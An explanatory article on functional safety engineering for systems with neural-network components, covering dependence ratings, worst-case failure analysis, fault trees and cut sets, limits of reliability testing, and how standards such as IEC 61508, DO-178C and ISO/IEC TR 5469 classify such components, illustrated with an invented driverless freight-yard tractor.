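# How much safe operation depends on a learned component: rating the dependence and designing the fallback

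## Why assessors ask about dependence and not only about accuracy

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of training examples. Engineers build learned components into cars, aircraft, robots, medical devices and chemical plants, mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

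Before a system with a learned component goes into service, an assessor (someone at the manufacturer, a certification body or a regulator) has to judge whether it is safe enough. The assessor needs to know the component's accuracy, which is the share of test examples it gets right, and also what happens when it gets one wrong. Consider a driverless vehicle that tows trailers around a freight yard and uses a learned detector to find pedestrians in its camera images. The vehicle also has a safety laser scanner, a conventional device that measures the distance to whatever is in front and stops the vehicle when something comes too close. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand. When it does, the scanner stops the vehicle abruptly. Without the scanner, the vehicle could hit and kill the pedestrian, even though the detector's accuracy would be the same.

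The detector is equally accurate in both cases, so the assessor also has to ask how much of the safety depends on it being right. A dependence rating classifies how far safe operation relies on a learned component behaving correctly. "Dependence rating" is a descriptive term for a family of methods. No single standard defines it, though several standards and regulators have their own scales for a similar purpose.

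### How learned components fail

With ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do, design it, and then write the code, and somebody can check each stage against the one before. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) splits this checking into three tasks: showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything in the code beyond the requirements does no harm. When such a program fails, an investigator can often trace the failure to a particular mistake, such as a wrong line of code or a forgotten requirement.

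These checks can establish very little about a neural network. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is largely why a network is used. Training examples replace the specification, but they don't define correct behavior in the cases they leave out. Assessors can't trace the design intent either, because no engineer chose any individual weight for a reason.

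The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, adds statistical reasons. Training seldom eliminates error on the training examples, and even zero error there guarantees nothing about new inputs. It is also hard to say what range of inputs the training data cover, since developers often use data collected for another purpose. Networks have difficulty detecting whether a new input resembles their training data, so a wrong answer can look just like a right one. In the report's example, a network labels an image of a school bus correctly, then labels it an ostrich after a change too small for the eye to see.

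On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the radar classified her as a vehicle, and then the lidar (a laser ranging sensor) switched between "vehicle" and "other", settled on "bicycle", changed to "unknown" and returned to "bicycle". The software never established a path for her. Each label was an ordinary output that would not have raised an alarm on its own. The car combined its sensor data particularly poorly, and newer designs do better, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for them.

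### Hazards, safe states and fallbacks

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, such as the yard vehicle rolling towards a person it has not detected. A safe state is one that the system can enter and remain in without unacceptable risk. For the yard vehicle, that means standing still with the brakes on. The safe state is a condition of the vehicle, not of its computer, so a detector that switches itself off does not achieve it if the vehicle keeps rolling.

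The fallback is whatever takes over when the learned component is not trusted, such as a stop, a simpler controller, a reduced service or a person. The monitor, which many authors call a "guard", determines whether the learned component's output may be used. In the yard vehicle, the scanner does both jobs crudely by overriding the detector's output and stopping the vehicle. Coverage is the share of the learned component's dangerous failures that the monitor and fallback together keep from causing harm. Coverage is commonly lower when the vehicle leaves its operating conditions, the range of environments and inputs for which its engineers designed it, or when there is a common cause, a single event or weakness that defeats both the learned component and its protection. Thick fog that blinds both the camera and the scanner is an example of a common cause.

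After a failure, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced function, as the yard vehicle would if it dropped to walking pace. A fail-operational system continues with full function. Graceful degradation means giving up function in planned steps instead of all at once.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the automotive literature and found that many publications use these terms without defining them, and that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not define them either. Some authors define "fail-operational" to mean that the system carries on as if nothing had happened, and others to mean only that it keeps enough function to reach a safe state. A supplier who promises a fail-operational brake could mean either. The paper also cites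 a caution from nuclear safety that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation.

The three ratings rest on these terms.

| Rating | Meaning | In the freight yard |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable | Every possible output, including none, leaves the system safe | A network counts pedestrians for traffic statistics, and no control function reads the count |
| Important | A failure raises risk or calls on other protection, but cannot cause harm unless something else fails too | The detector misses a person, and the scanner stops the vehicle in time |
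| Essential | At least one failure exists that nothing independent of the component can keep from causing harm in the time available | The detector misses a person, and there is no scanner |

The words "in the time available" matter because the detector becomes essential again if the vehicle drives so fast that it needs five metres to stop and the scanner reaches only four. The rating applies to the component as installed, at a given speed and with given protection around it, so the same network can have different ratings in two vehicles.

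### What testing can and cannot settle

Assessors would have little need to ask about dependence if testing could show that a learned component practically never fails. Testing can come close to showing this for modest reliability targets, but not for demanding ones, because the amount of testing required grows as the permitted failure rate falls and eventually becomes impractical.

Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program receives inputs more or less at random, and some of them trigger a flaw. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the failure rate λ is Kp per hour, and the chance of no failure in n hours is very nearly e^(−λn).

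Suppose a test runs for n hours with no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate λ at which there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, a tester therefore needs about 3/λ failure-free hours. The table applies this to the levels that Bloomfield and Rushby roughly label weak, modest and strong assurance.

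| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night | A hundred units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand (weak) | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One in a million (modest) | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion (strong) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The figure of one in a billion comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should not occur in the whole life of an aircraft type, some 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Other papers frame the problem differently and reach roughly similar figures. Bloomfield and Rushby give 115,000 years, but for a weaker claim, because a billion failure-free hours justify only an even bet that the next billion will be failure-free too. Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and calculate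 an expected wait of 114 years for the first failure even with 10,000 copies on test.

Even the shorter tests are valid only if the inputs are a fair random sample of real use, somebody judges every output correctly, and the future resembles the past. The last condition is hard to meet for a learned component, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input. After an update, the tester has to restart the test or justify counting the earlier hours.

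The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image recognition benchmark, with the one-in-a-billion rates of critical software, and call the gap essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone. The comparison mixes errors per image with failures over time. A detector sees the same pedestrian in many frames, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a person in one is likely to miss her in the next. If errors in different frames were independent, seven frames would be enough to bridge the gap, since 0.05 to the seventh power is below one in a billion.

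Engineers certify aircraft by combining a feasible amount of testing with prior confidence, gained from examining the design, that the software contains few or no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, with 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, n hours without failure make about 10n further hours without failure likely, and evidence from each year in service then supports the next. Engineers mostly lack this prior confidence for a neural network, because nobody can examine its design in the way this requires. That leaves testing, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that testing can justify "relatively modest".

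### Early networks in flight control and advisory roles

Engineers faced this problem long before the current wave of deep learning. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) described for NASA how to check the neural networks in an experimental flight control system for a modified F-15 fighter. One network took in eight quantities, including speed, altitude and angle of attack, and produced 44 values describing how the aircraft responds to its controls. Its weights stayed fixed in flight, which should have made it easier to check, but they reported that "no standard methods" for checking such networks existed. The sample specification allowed a maximum error of 15% and required an average error below 5%. The network flew only as experimental software, in a restricted range of conditions that excluded landing.

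In one trial described in the report, training stopped after 100 rounds with a report of success, although the network had not learned its task. The correct outputs were so small that almost any answer fell within the permitted error, so a good error figure was almost no evidence that the network worked. The specification also called for engineers to measure how much the flying depends on the network being right, by doubling and halving three of the most important values and confirming that the aircraft still flew acceptably.

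In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly found that safety-critical uses of neural networks in medicine, industrial control and defence were typically only advisory, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Industry had kept dependence low by leaving the decision to someone or something else. Kurd and Kelly wanted networks to move beyond advisory roles, and proposed that developers show that the network itself has learned the intended function, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs, and creates no hazardous outputs. They left the detailed evidence for these claims to later work.

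### Assuring the component or assuring the system

Their proposal belongs to one of two positions that still divide the field. Bloomfield and Rushby call it the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers train, analyse, test and restrict the learned component until they have grounds to rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the "dependability" perspective, in which engineers design the surrounding system to depend as little as possible on the component. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make the same distinction in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, where they say that a system can use an AI component safely even if the component itself is not safe.

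If testing can't show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours, it makes sense to design the system so that safety depends on something else. For example, an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation and guidance to hold it there, whatever its network outputs. Winther and Fredriksen add that making a network easier to assure usually means constraining it, which sacrifices some of the ability that made it attractive. If safety depends on other components, the network can be as capable as its designers can make it, and can even go on learning in service.

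They work this out for two plants that receive an AI upgrade. One already has a separate safety function that shuts it down in an emergency. In the upgrade, a network takes over routine control, and a monitor hands control back to the old control logic when the plant drifts. If the network misbehaves and the monitor misses it, the safety function shuts the plant down. The shutdown is expensive, but the plant is as safe as it was before the upgrade, provided the new parts cannot interfere with the safety function. The network is therefore rated "important" at most.

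The other plant has no separate safety function, so the old control logic has to keep it safe. The engineers must show that the monitor detects trouble and switches in time, that the old logic can always recover from the state the plant is in when it takes over, and that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. This is close to the verified-controller design, in which analysis has shown a simple controller to be safe within stated limits. If the plant can change state so fast that it becomes unsafe before the switch takes effect, the fallback doesn't work and the network is essential.

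Perception provides the best argument for working on the learned component itself. A monitor can check a planned manoeuvre only against a picture of the surroundings, and on a public road a neural network usually produces that picture. Radar-based automatic emergency braking is a conventional guard against forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US classification with 37 categories of accident. A guard that brakes hard whenever there is doubt also creates new dangers. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a cable under the road could replace learned lane-keeping, which is realistic in a freight yard but much less so across a national road network. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving. In those cases, ruling out any reliance on learned perception means giving up the application.

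Neither side denies that there is a spectrum between the two positions, and their disagreement in a given case is largely about whether some protection exists that does not itself need the learned component and can act in time. If it does, the system approach has better evidence behind it, because engineers know how to assure a scanner and a brake. Without such protection, the only option left is careful work on the component, which is worth doing, but no present method can reduce its failure rate to one in a billion hours. The operator can then accept a higher risk or change the job. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated learned perception to share the road with traffic and pedestrians, but not to run on its own track.

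## Working out what happens when the learned component fails

An assessor carries out a failure analysis to find out whether any protection would still work without the learned component. Engineers used this kind of analysis on pumps, valves and relays long before they applied it to neural networks, and they usually combine two methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, they work out how each part could fail and what would happen as a result. They also draw a fault tree, which starts from a hazard and shows which failures could cause it.

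Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes the chain of events that the analysis has to follow. A gap in the training data, for example, leaves the network with a weakness. Some input then exposes the weakness, and the network produces a wrong output. The wrong output leads to an unsafe action only if nothing downstream makes up for it. Developers can work on the early links of this chain by collecting better data and training again. A dependence rating is about the last link, and the assessor can reach it in six steps:

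1. Draw the boundary of the component and of the system around it.
2. List the ways the component can fail.
3. Replace the component with the worst output it could produce, and trace each case to a hazard.
4. List everything else that would prevent harm.
5. Check that this protection is independent of the component and fast enough.
6. Combine the results in a fault tree and read off the rating.

### The yard vehicle

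The yard vehicle is an invented example with ordinary parts. It is an electric tractor that pulls loaded trailers between a warehouse and its loading docks, in a yard where people also walk. A front camera feeds the learned detector, which marks the position of each person in the image. A conventional driving program, running on the same computer as the detector, follows a stored route and brakes gently when the detector reports someone in or near the vehicle's path.

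The laser scanner sits on the front bumper, low enough to detect a person lying on the ground. If anything enters a fixed protective zone ahead of the vehicle, the scanner uses its own wiring to cut the motor and brake hard. It cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, but it does not need to because it stops the vehicle for either.

The main hazard is that the vehicle keeps moving towards a person until it is too close to stop. A smaller hazard is that rough braking throws a load off a trailer.

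### Drawing the boundary

It is not always obvious where a learned component ends. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft comes close to an area marked with No Entry signs. A neural network looks for a sign in each camera image, and a second program confirms the sign only if the network finds it in enough of twelve consecutive images. An earlier analysis counted this confirmation step as part of the braking controller, but Pai counts it as part of the learned component because it is inseparable from the detection.

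The choice of boundary can change the rating. A confirmation step outside the boundary looks like a separate layer of protection. It makes up for a few scattered misses, but its only input is the network's output, so it can't help if the network misses the sign in all twelve images. For the yard vehicle, the component should include the camera, the network and the computer they share with the driving program.

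The outer boundary needs just as much thought. The consultancy Adelard wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, on how to judge AI in nuclear plants. The report warns against limiting the analysis to the technology, and recommends including operators, connected systems, data sources and organisational procedures. In the freight yard, the boundary should include the people who clean the camera lens and secure the loads. It should also include the shift manager if they can switch off the scanner when it keeps stopping for blown litter.

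### Listing the failures

Some failures have nothing to do with learning, such as a computer crash that stops the output or a slowdown that delays it. The other failures are specific to the network, and most of them look like normal operation from outside. Adelard lists values that are too high or too low, false alarms, missed detections, and a sensitivity to noise that can make the output oscillate while the true situation stays constant.

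A network can also be wrong in the same way every time. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat background snow as evidence of a bear. Such a system would probably mistake a bear on grass for a dog, however many pictures of that bear it received. A network that does not learn in service always gives the same output for the same input, as Pai points out, so running it again on the same input does not correct an error.

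An attacker can also choose the output. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and similar changes to objects. The National Academies found in 2025 that networks had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on one well-established benchmark for resistance to such attacks.

The table goes through these cases for the yard vehicle, with the scanner installed.

| Failure of the detector | What the vehicle does | What prevents harm |
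|---|---|---|
| No output | Carries on at its last speed | The driving program brakes when no new output arrives; if the whole computer has frozen, the scanner |
| Late output | Brakes too late for someone who has just stepped out | The scanner |
| Plausible but wrong output ("nobody there") | Drives on at normal speed | The scanner |
| Persistent bias (everyone appears two metres farther away than they are) | Brakes too late every time | The scanner |
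| Oscillation (a person appears and disappears) | Brakes and accelerates in turn, jerking the trailers | A delay in the driving program before it restarts |
| Output chosen by an attacker | Drives on, at a place and time that suit the attacker | The scanner, unless the attacker has disabled it too |

Engineers sometimes extend such a list with guidewords. For each flow of data, they ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, or something else in its place.

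### Assuming the worst output

Adelard concludes that nobody can identify every way a learned component might fail, because nobody can fully specify what it should do. The assessor handles this by imagining that the network has been replaced with a device that always produces the most harmful output available. The analysis then doesn't depend on why the output is wrong, so it also covers failures that nobody thought of.

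The detector's worst output depends on the hazard. When the hazard is hitting a person, the worst output is an empty list of pedestrians when someone is ahead, and when it is throwing off a load, the worst output is repeated reports of a person who isn't there. The driving program brakes gently whatever the detector reports and waits before it restarts, so false reports delay the trailers without shaking them. The assessor rates the detector separately for each hazard and uses the most serious result as its overall rating.

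The effect of a failure also depends on how long it lasts. If the detector produces ten outputs a second, the vehicle can safely lose one of them. Burton notes that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian" is too vague, and that engineers have to state how many errors in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. For the rating, the assessor should assume that the error lasts, since misses tend to repeat from one image to the next.

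The rating concerns what the component could cause, so it allows for a network that behaves like a device built to do harm, even though a real one hardly ever will. That assumption would be a poor way to estimate how often accidents happen. For the rating, an assessor may rule out an output only if something conventional, such as the output format, a limiter or a mechanical stop, makes it impossible, so good test results are not sufficient grounds.

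### Checking the protection

For each hazardous output, the assessor lists whatever else would prevent harm. In the yard, this could be the scanner, the brakes, a supervisor watching the camera picture from an office, and the pedestrian, who may jump out of the way. The assessor doesn't rely on the pedestrian, and counts the others only if they keep working when the detector has failed.

Later improvements can easily make the fallback depend on the learned detector. Suppose the vehicle keeps making emergency stops beside lamp posts, so the engineers let the computer shrink the scanner's protective zone wherever the detector finds no people. This ends the stops, but when the detector misses a pedestrian, the computer also shrinks the zone that should have protected her, so one wrong output defeats both layers.

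*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety layers for autonomous systems, draws a distinction that helps to catch this. A function *depends* on another if it can inherit the other's faults, and *uses* it if the faults cannot get through. The scanner can send its measurements to the detector and remain independent, but it depends on the detector if the detector's output sets the scanner's zone. The assessor therefore has to trace every signal into the protection, as well as the protection's power supply and the computer it runs on.

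Whether the response is fast enough can be calculated. The aircraft in Pai's example taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. At that speed it covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 20 more while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect signs at distances of up to 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for the network to find the sign and raise the alert. Each further second of delay means the aircraft stops about 15 metres farther on. The same calculation for the yard vehicle determines whether its scanner counts as protection.

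People are often too slow to intervene when a learned component fails. Adelard says that supervision works only if the operator can recognise when to step in and then bring the system to a safe state in time. The supervisor in the office may have a few seconds at best to see the pedestrian, realise that the vehicle is not braking and press a button. An assessor would need strong evidence before listing the supervisor as protection.

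Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems, recommend looking for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might not hold. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false. For example, the claim that the scanner always stops the vehicle in time fails if a person can walk into the side of a trailer, which the scanner does not cover. Other defeaters leave the claim open but weaken the evidence for it, as when engineers did all their braking tests on dry ground. Because of the first defeater, the scanner does not count as protection for a person beside the trailers, and the assessor has to ask separately whether anything relies on the detector there.

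### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree puts the hazard at the top and its causes underneath. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them have to happen. The branches end in basic events, such as the scanner failing to stop the vehicle.

The method is decades old. The US nuclear industry turned to numerical risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its regulator published a fault tree handbook in 1981 that became the leading guide. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that the agency avoided further numerical analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

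Suppose that a person is already in the yard vehicle's path. Let B mean that the brakes fail, D that the detector fails to report the person, and S that the scanner fails to stop the vehicle. Then the hazard H occurs when

H = B OR (D AND S).

A cut set is any combination of failures that causes the hazard. It is minimal if removing any one failure leaves a combination that no longer causes the hazard. The yard vehicle has two minimal cut sets, {B} and {D, S}. The combination {B, D} also causes the hazard, but it is not minimal because B alone is enough. Engineers call a cut set with one member a single point of failure.

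The learned component is rated essential if one of its failures forms a cut set alone, important if its failures appear only in larger minimal cut sets, and tolerable if they appear in no minimal cut set. The next table applies these ratings to four versions of the yard vehicle.

| Version | Minimal cut sets | Rating of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | {brakes}, {detector} | Essential |
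| Scanner with its own wiring | {brakes}, {detector, scanner} | Important |
| Scanner wired through the detector's computer | {brakes}, {computer}, {detector, scanner} | Essential |
| Detector sets the size of the scanner's zone | {brakes}, {detector} | Essential |

In the third version, a frozen computer gives no pedestrian positions and also blocks the scanner's signal to the brakes. The computer is part of the learned component as installed, so a failure of the learned component can cause harm by itself. Three of the four vehicles have a scanner, but only one is rated as less dependent on the learned component because of it. The brakes are a single point of failure in all four vehicles, so they need particular care, which engineers know how to provide.

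*BFL* (2022), a paper on a logic for fault trees, also defines minimal path sets, which are the smallest sets of events that prevent the hazard by not happening. With the separately wired scanner, these sets are {B, D} and {B, S}, so the person is safe if the brakes work and either the detector or the scanner works. A component is essential only if every path set includes at least one of its failures, and {B, S} includes none of the detector's. To lower a component's rating, a designer therefore has to add a way to prevent the hazard that doesn't depend on that component.

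Two errors in drawing the tree can hide an essential component. The first is to enter "person in the path" as a basic event. The vehicle without a scanner then gets the cut set {person in the path, detector}, which has two members, so it looks as if two things must go wrong. But people walk in the yard every day, and their presence is not a failure of any protection. Only failures, including human ones, should count towards the size of a set. *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, an entry in AIChE's glossary for chemical engineers, explicitly includes human failures.

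The other error is to enter "detector fails" as a single event and consider only the case where the detector crashes. Each failure in the earlier table that behaves differently needs its own event.

Cut sets give no probabilities. A pair of failures may be common or extremely rare, and it takes a separate calculation to tell which.

### Needed for the service or needed for safety

A vehicle needs its perception network to do its job, but the network is essential to safety only if the vehicle cannot reach a safe state without it. If the yard vehicle's detector shuts down, the vehicle stops, which delays the trailers but injures nobody.

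O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, measured failures that caused a collision separately from those that didn't. They trained a small network to move a simulated robot to a goal without hitting an obstacle that crossed its path, and ran it in 100,000 random scenarios. It succeeded in 90.35% of them. In 4.18% the robot failed to reach the goal but hit nothing, which they call a task failure. In the other 5.47% it hit the obstacle, which they call a harmful failure.

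The two kinds of failure occurred under different conditions. The network had learned to wait until the obstacle had passed, so the robot ran out of time when the obstacle moved very slowly, which was annoying but safe. All the collisions occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches out. The success rate counts both kinds of failure equally, so it doesn't show how many were collisions. O'Brien and colleagues then used the harmful failures to design a separate safety function, which in one example reduced them by a factor of 700 while the success rate stayed high. That figure comes from a simple simulation, but it shows how much safety can improve without retraining the network.

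Poor service can still become a safety problem because of how people react to it. Adelard warns that if a learned sensor raises too many false alarms, operators may start to ignore the genuine ones too. If the yard vehicle stops for no reason twenty times a day, somebody will want to switch off whatever is stopping it.

### Three ways to justify a component that can fail

Once the analysis is complete, the operator has to argue that the system may go into service. Adelard sets out three claims that such an argument can use:

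- The system can tolerate failure of the AI, because even a wrong output does not cause a hazard.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, or people, prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but the remaining risk is justified because the AI prevents or reduces larger ones.

One system may need all three claims, since different hazards can call for different ones. The claims correspond roughly to the three ratings. The first fits a tolerable component, and the second fits an important one if the other protection is independent. With an essential component, the operator can make only the third claim for hazards that nothing independent prevents.

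Showing that the system is safe for every possible output is enough to support the first claim. The system does not have to judge whether an output is correct, and continues normally either way. This works only if the engineers know the full range of outputs, so something other than the network must limit that range. The data format may do this, since a 16-bit integer can take only 65,536 values. Conventional software can also cap the output, or a mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening too far.

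Engineers also have to check combinations and sequences of outputs. If a network sets both the temperature and the flow in a process, each may be safe across its own range, but high temperature with low flow may not be. A network that adjusts the yard vehicle's acceleration between two safe limits could still jerk the trailers by jumping from one limit to the other several times a second, so the engineers would have to limit the rate of change too. For a system that plans long sequences of actions, such as a robot moving freely around a plant, nobody can check all the possibilities. Adelard expects the test to work only where the outputs are simple or the system is physically constrained, such as a robot confined to an enclosed space where it cannot do any damage.

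A component can pass the test without being useful. Adelard points out that even a random number generator could pass it. UK nuclear operators must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, so they would also have to explain why they prefer the network to a conventional alternative.

The third claim can be reasonable. A robot that takes over work in a radioactive area spares a person the exposure, which is worthwhile if its failures are minor and easy to recover from. But if a worker has to go in and rescue the robot, the recovery may be more dangerous than the original job. This claim also requires the most evidence about the network, because the operator has to weigh the harm it prevents against the harm it causes, and testing can establish only modest failure rates. Adelard doubts that a marginal improvement on some inputs would justify new hazards. Even a successful argument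 leaves the component essential, though it explains why the operator accepts the dependence.

### Common mistakes

Aviation practice requires engineers to consider both loss of function and malfunction, and Pai's example has a separate entry for each. The two can overlap. In Pai's example, when the network runs normally but misses the No Entry sign, the crew gets no alert and does not know that one is missing. Analysts used to conventional electronics often consider only what happens when the component stops producing output. For the yard vehicle, that is the easiest case, because the driving program can detect the missing output and brake. Analysts who considered only that case would judge the detector harmless even without a scanner.

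A component that only gives advice can still cause harm. In principle the operator can check the advice against other information, but Adelard asks whether they will have the time, experience and knowledge to do so, particularly if the company bought the AI to speed up the work or employ less skilled staff. A critical fact missing from the advice can be harder to spot than a false statement. Operators also come to rely on a system that is usually right.

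In Pai's braking example, failure of the alert counts as minor because pilots are supposed to watch for the signs themselves, with the alert as a backup in case they are distracted. This holds only while pilots keep watching. An assessor can test an advisory role by assuming that the operator follows the advice and asking what would still prevent harm. If nothing would, the component is essential, whatever its official role.

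The third mistake is to give credit for protection that uses the same sensor as the learned component. Suppose the engineers replace the yard vehicle's scanner with a second network that checks the first one's results on the same camera images. A dirty lens or low sun can make both networks fail. If the second network is an exact copy, it will also repeat every mistake of the first. Training it on the same examples in a different order may help, but Adelard calls the effect of such changes unpredictable, and they don't help the network detect people who are missing from the training data.

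The same goes for a network's confidence score for its own output, which Adelard says nobody should treat as a probability. It also applies to a learned detector of operating conditions. The National Academies give the example of a car designed to drive itself only in good weather, which uses computer vision to check for fog. If the vision system misses the fog, the car keeps driving in conditions where its other vision functions may also fail.

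## Rating scales in standards and regulation

Once the failure analysis has shown that a learned component is essential or important, the developer has to express that result in the terms of the standard that governs the product. Each standard has its own scale, and the component's rating on it determines how much analysis and testing the developer must do. Different committees built these scales for different purposes, so the same component can rate near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

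### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which concerns electronic and computer-based equipment that protects people from hazards. It gives each safety function, such as stopping the yard vehicle when something enters the scanner's zone, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 (strictest). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes the level as a target probability of dangerous failure for one defined function. Engineers derive the target from the hazard and assign it first to the function that guards against that hazard, then to the equipment that performs the function, so a component has a SIL only because of the function it performs.

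Other industries have similar scales. The table lines them up by approximate hourly failure rate, using figures from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

| Failures per hour | General (IEC 61508) | Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | Aircraft software (DO-178C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | | | A |
| One in a hundred million | SIL 4 | D | |
| One in ten million | SIL 3 | B and C | B |
| One in a million | SIL 2 | A | |
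| One in a hundred thousand | SIL 1 | | C |
| One in a thousand | | | D |

Level A is the strictest level in aviation but the least strict of the four in cars, so a buyer cannot judge the claim "developed to level A" without knowing which standard the supplier means.

The failure rates are also less precise than they appear. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that SIL 4 on railways covers a band from one failure in 100 million hours to one in a billion. The paper equates this with one failure every 100,000 years, but that is right only at the strict end of the band, and the other end is about one every 11,000 years. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3. The paper adds that railways do not currently use AI for tasks where a mistake could kill, such as spotting an obstacle on the track.

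The SIL also affects which methods a developer should use. IEC 61508 marks techniques as recommended or not recommended at each level, and it marks artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Safety engineers disagree about what that entry covers, as part of a larger dispute about whether AI needs its own integrity levels.

### Aviation levels and the credit for independence

In aviation, the development assurance level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets the objectives that the developer must meet at each level.

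| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | C | 62 |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | D | 26 |
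| No effect on safety | E | None |

The large drop in the work required of the developer comes between levels C and D. At level C, the developer still has to write detailed requirements for the software and review the source code against them. Level D does not require that review. Nobody can write detailed requirements for the individual weights of a neural network, so for a learned component the step from C to D matters far more than the step from A to B.

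A component's level can be lower than the severity of the hazard would suggest if something independent shares the job. The rules are in ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. Engineers first identify each group of functions or parts whose errors would together cause the failure, which is the development-error version of a minimal cut set. If one member can cause a catastrophic failure alone, it has to be level A. If it takes errors in two independent members, the developer can choose between two arrangements:

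- One member is level A. The other has the level that its own worst individual effect calls for, but no lower than C.
- Both members are level B.

For a hazardous failure, each required level is one lower, so either one member is B and the other can be as low as D, or both are C.

With a learned component, the unequal split is usually better because it assigns the more demanding level to the conventional part, which engineers know how to develop to that standard. An equal split would require the network to meet level B or C. Where a failure would be catastrophic, however, neither part can be assigned a level below C, so one independent backup is not enough to let the network be developed to the easier level D.

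The guidelines require two kinds of independence before a developer can claim this credit. The two functions must have different requirements, so that a mistake in one set does not appear in the other. Different people or methods must also develop the parts, so that they do not share a design error. Two copies of one network meet neither condition. The credit applies only to the rigour of development, so the aircraft must still meet its target for random hardware failures.

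### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Integrity and assurance levels predate proposals to use neural networks in safety systems. The main published scale written for AI is in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted without changes as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The scale classifies a use of AI by what the AI does in relation to the safety function and by how well engineers can check the technology. The report uses "E/E/PE system" for any electrical, electronic or programmable system.

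| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Used in a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions about the system's function |
| A2 | Used in a safety-relevant system, where it cannot make such decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only during development, where the function developed with it can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only during development, where no automated decision-making is possible |
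| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Not part of a safety function, with no impact on it because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour |

The order of the levels doesn't always match the danger. A diagnostic network at A2 could be the only thing that reveals a failed brake, or one of many checks, and a note in TR 5469 warns that the evaluation can change depending on which it is. The example for level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The yard vehicle's detector makes this less frequent, because the vehicle slows down for most pedestrians before the scanner has to stop it.

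The technology class depends on what engineers can show about the AI. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no known set of methods achieves it. One component can contain technology from several classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

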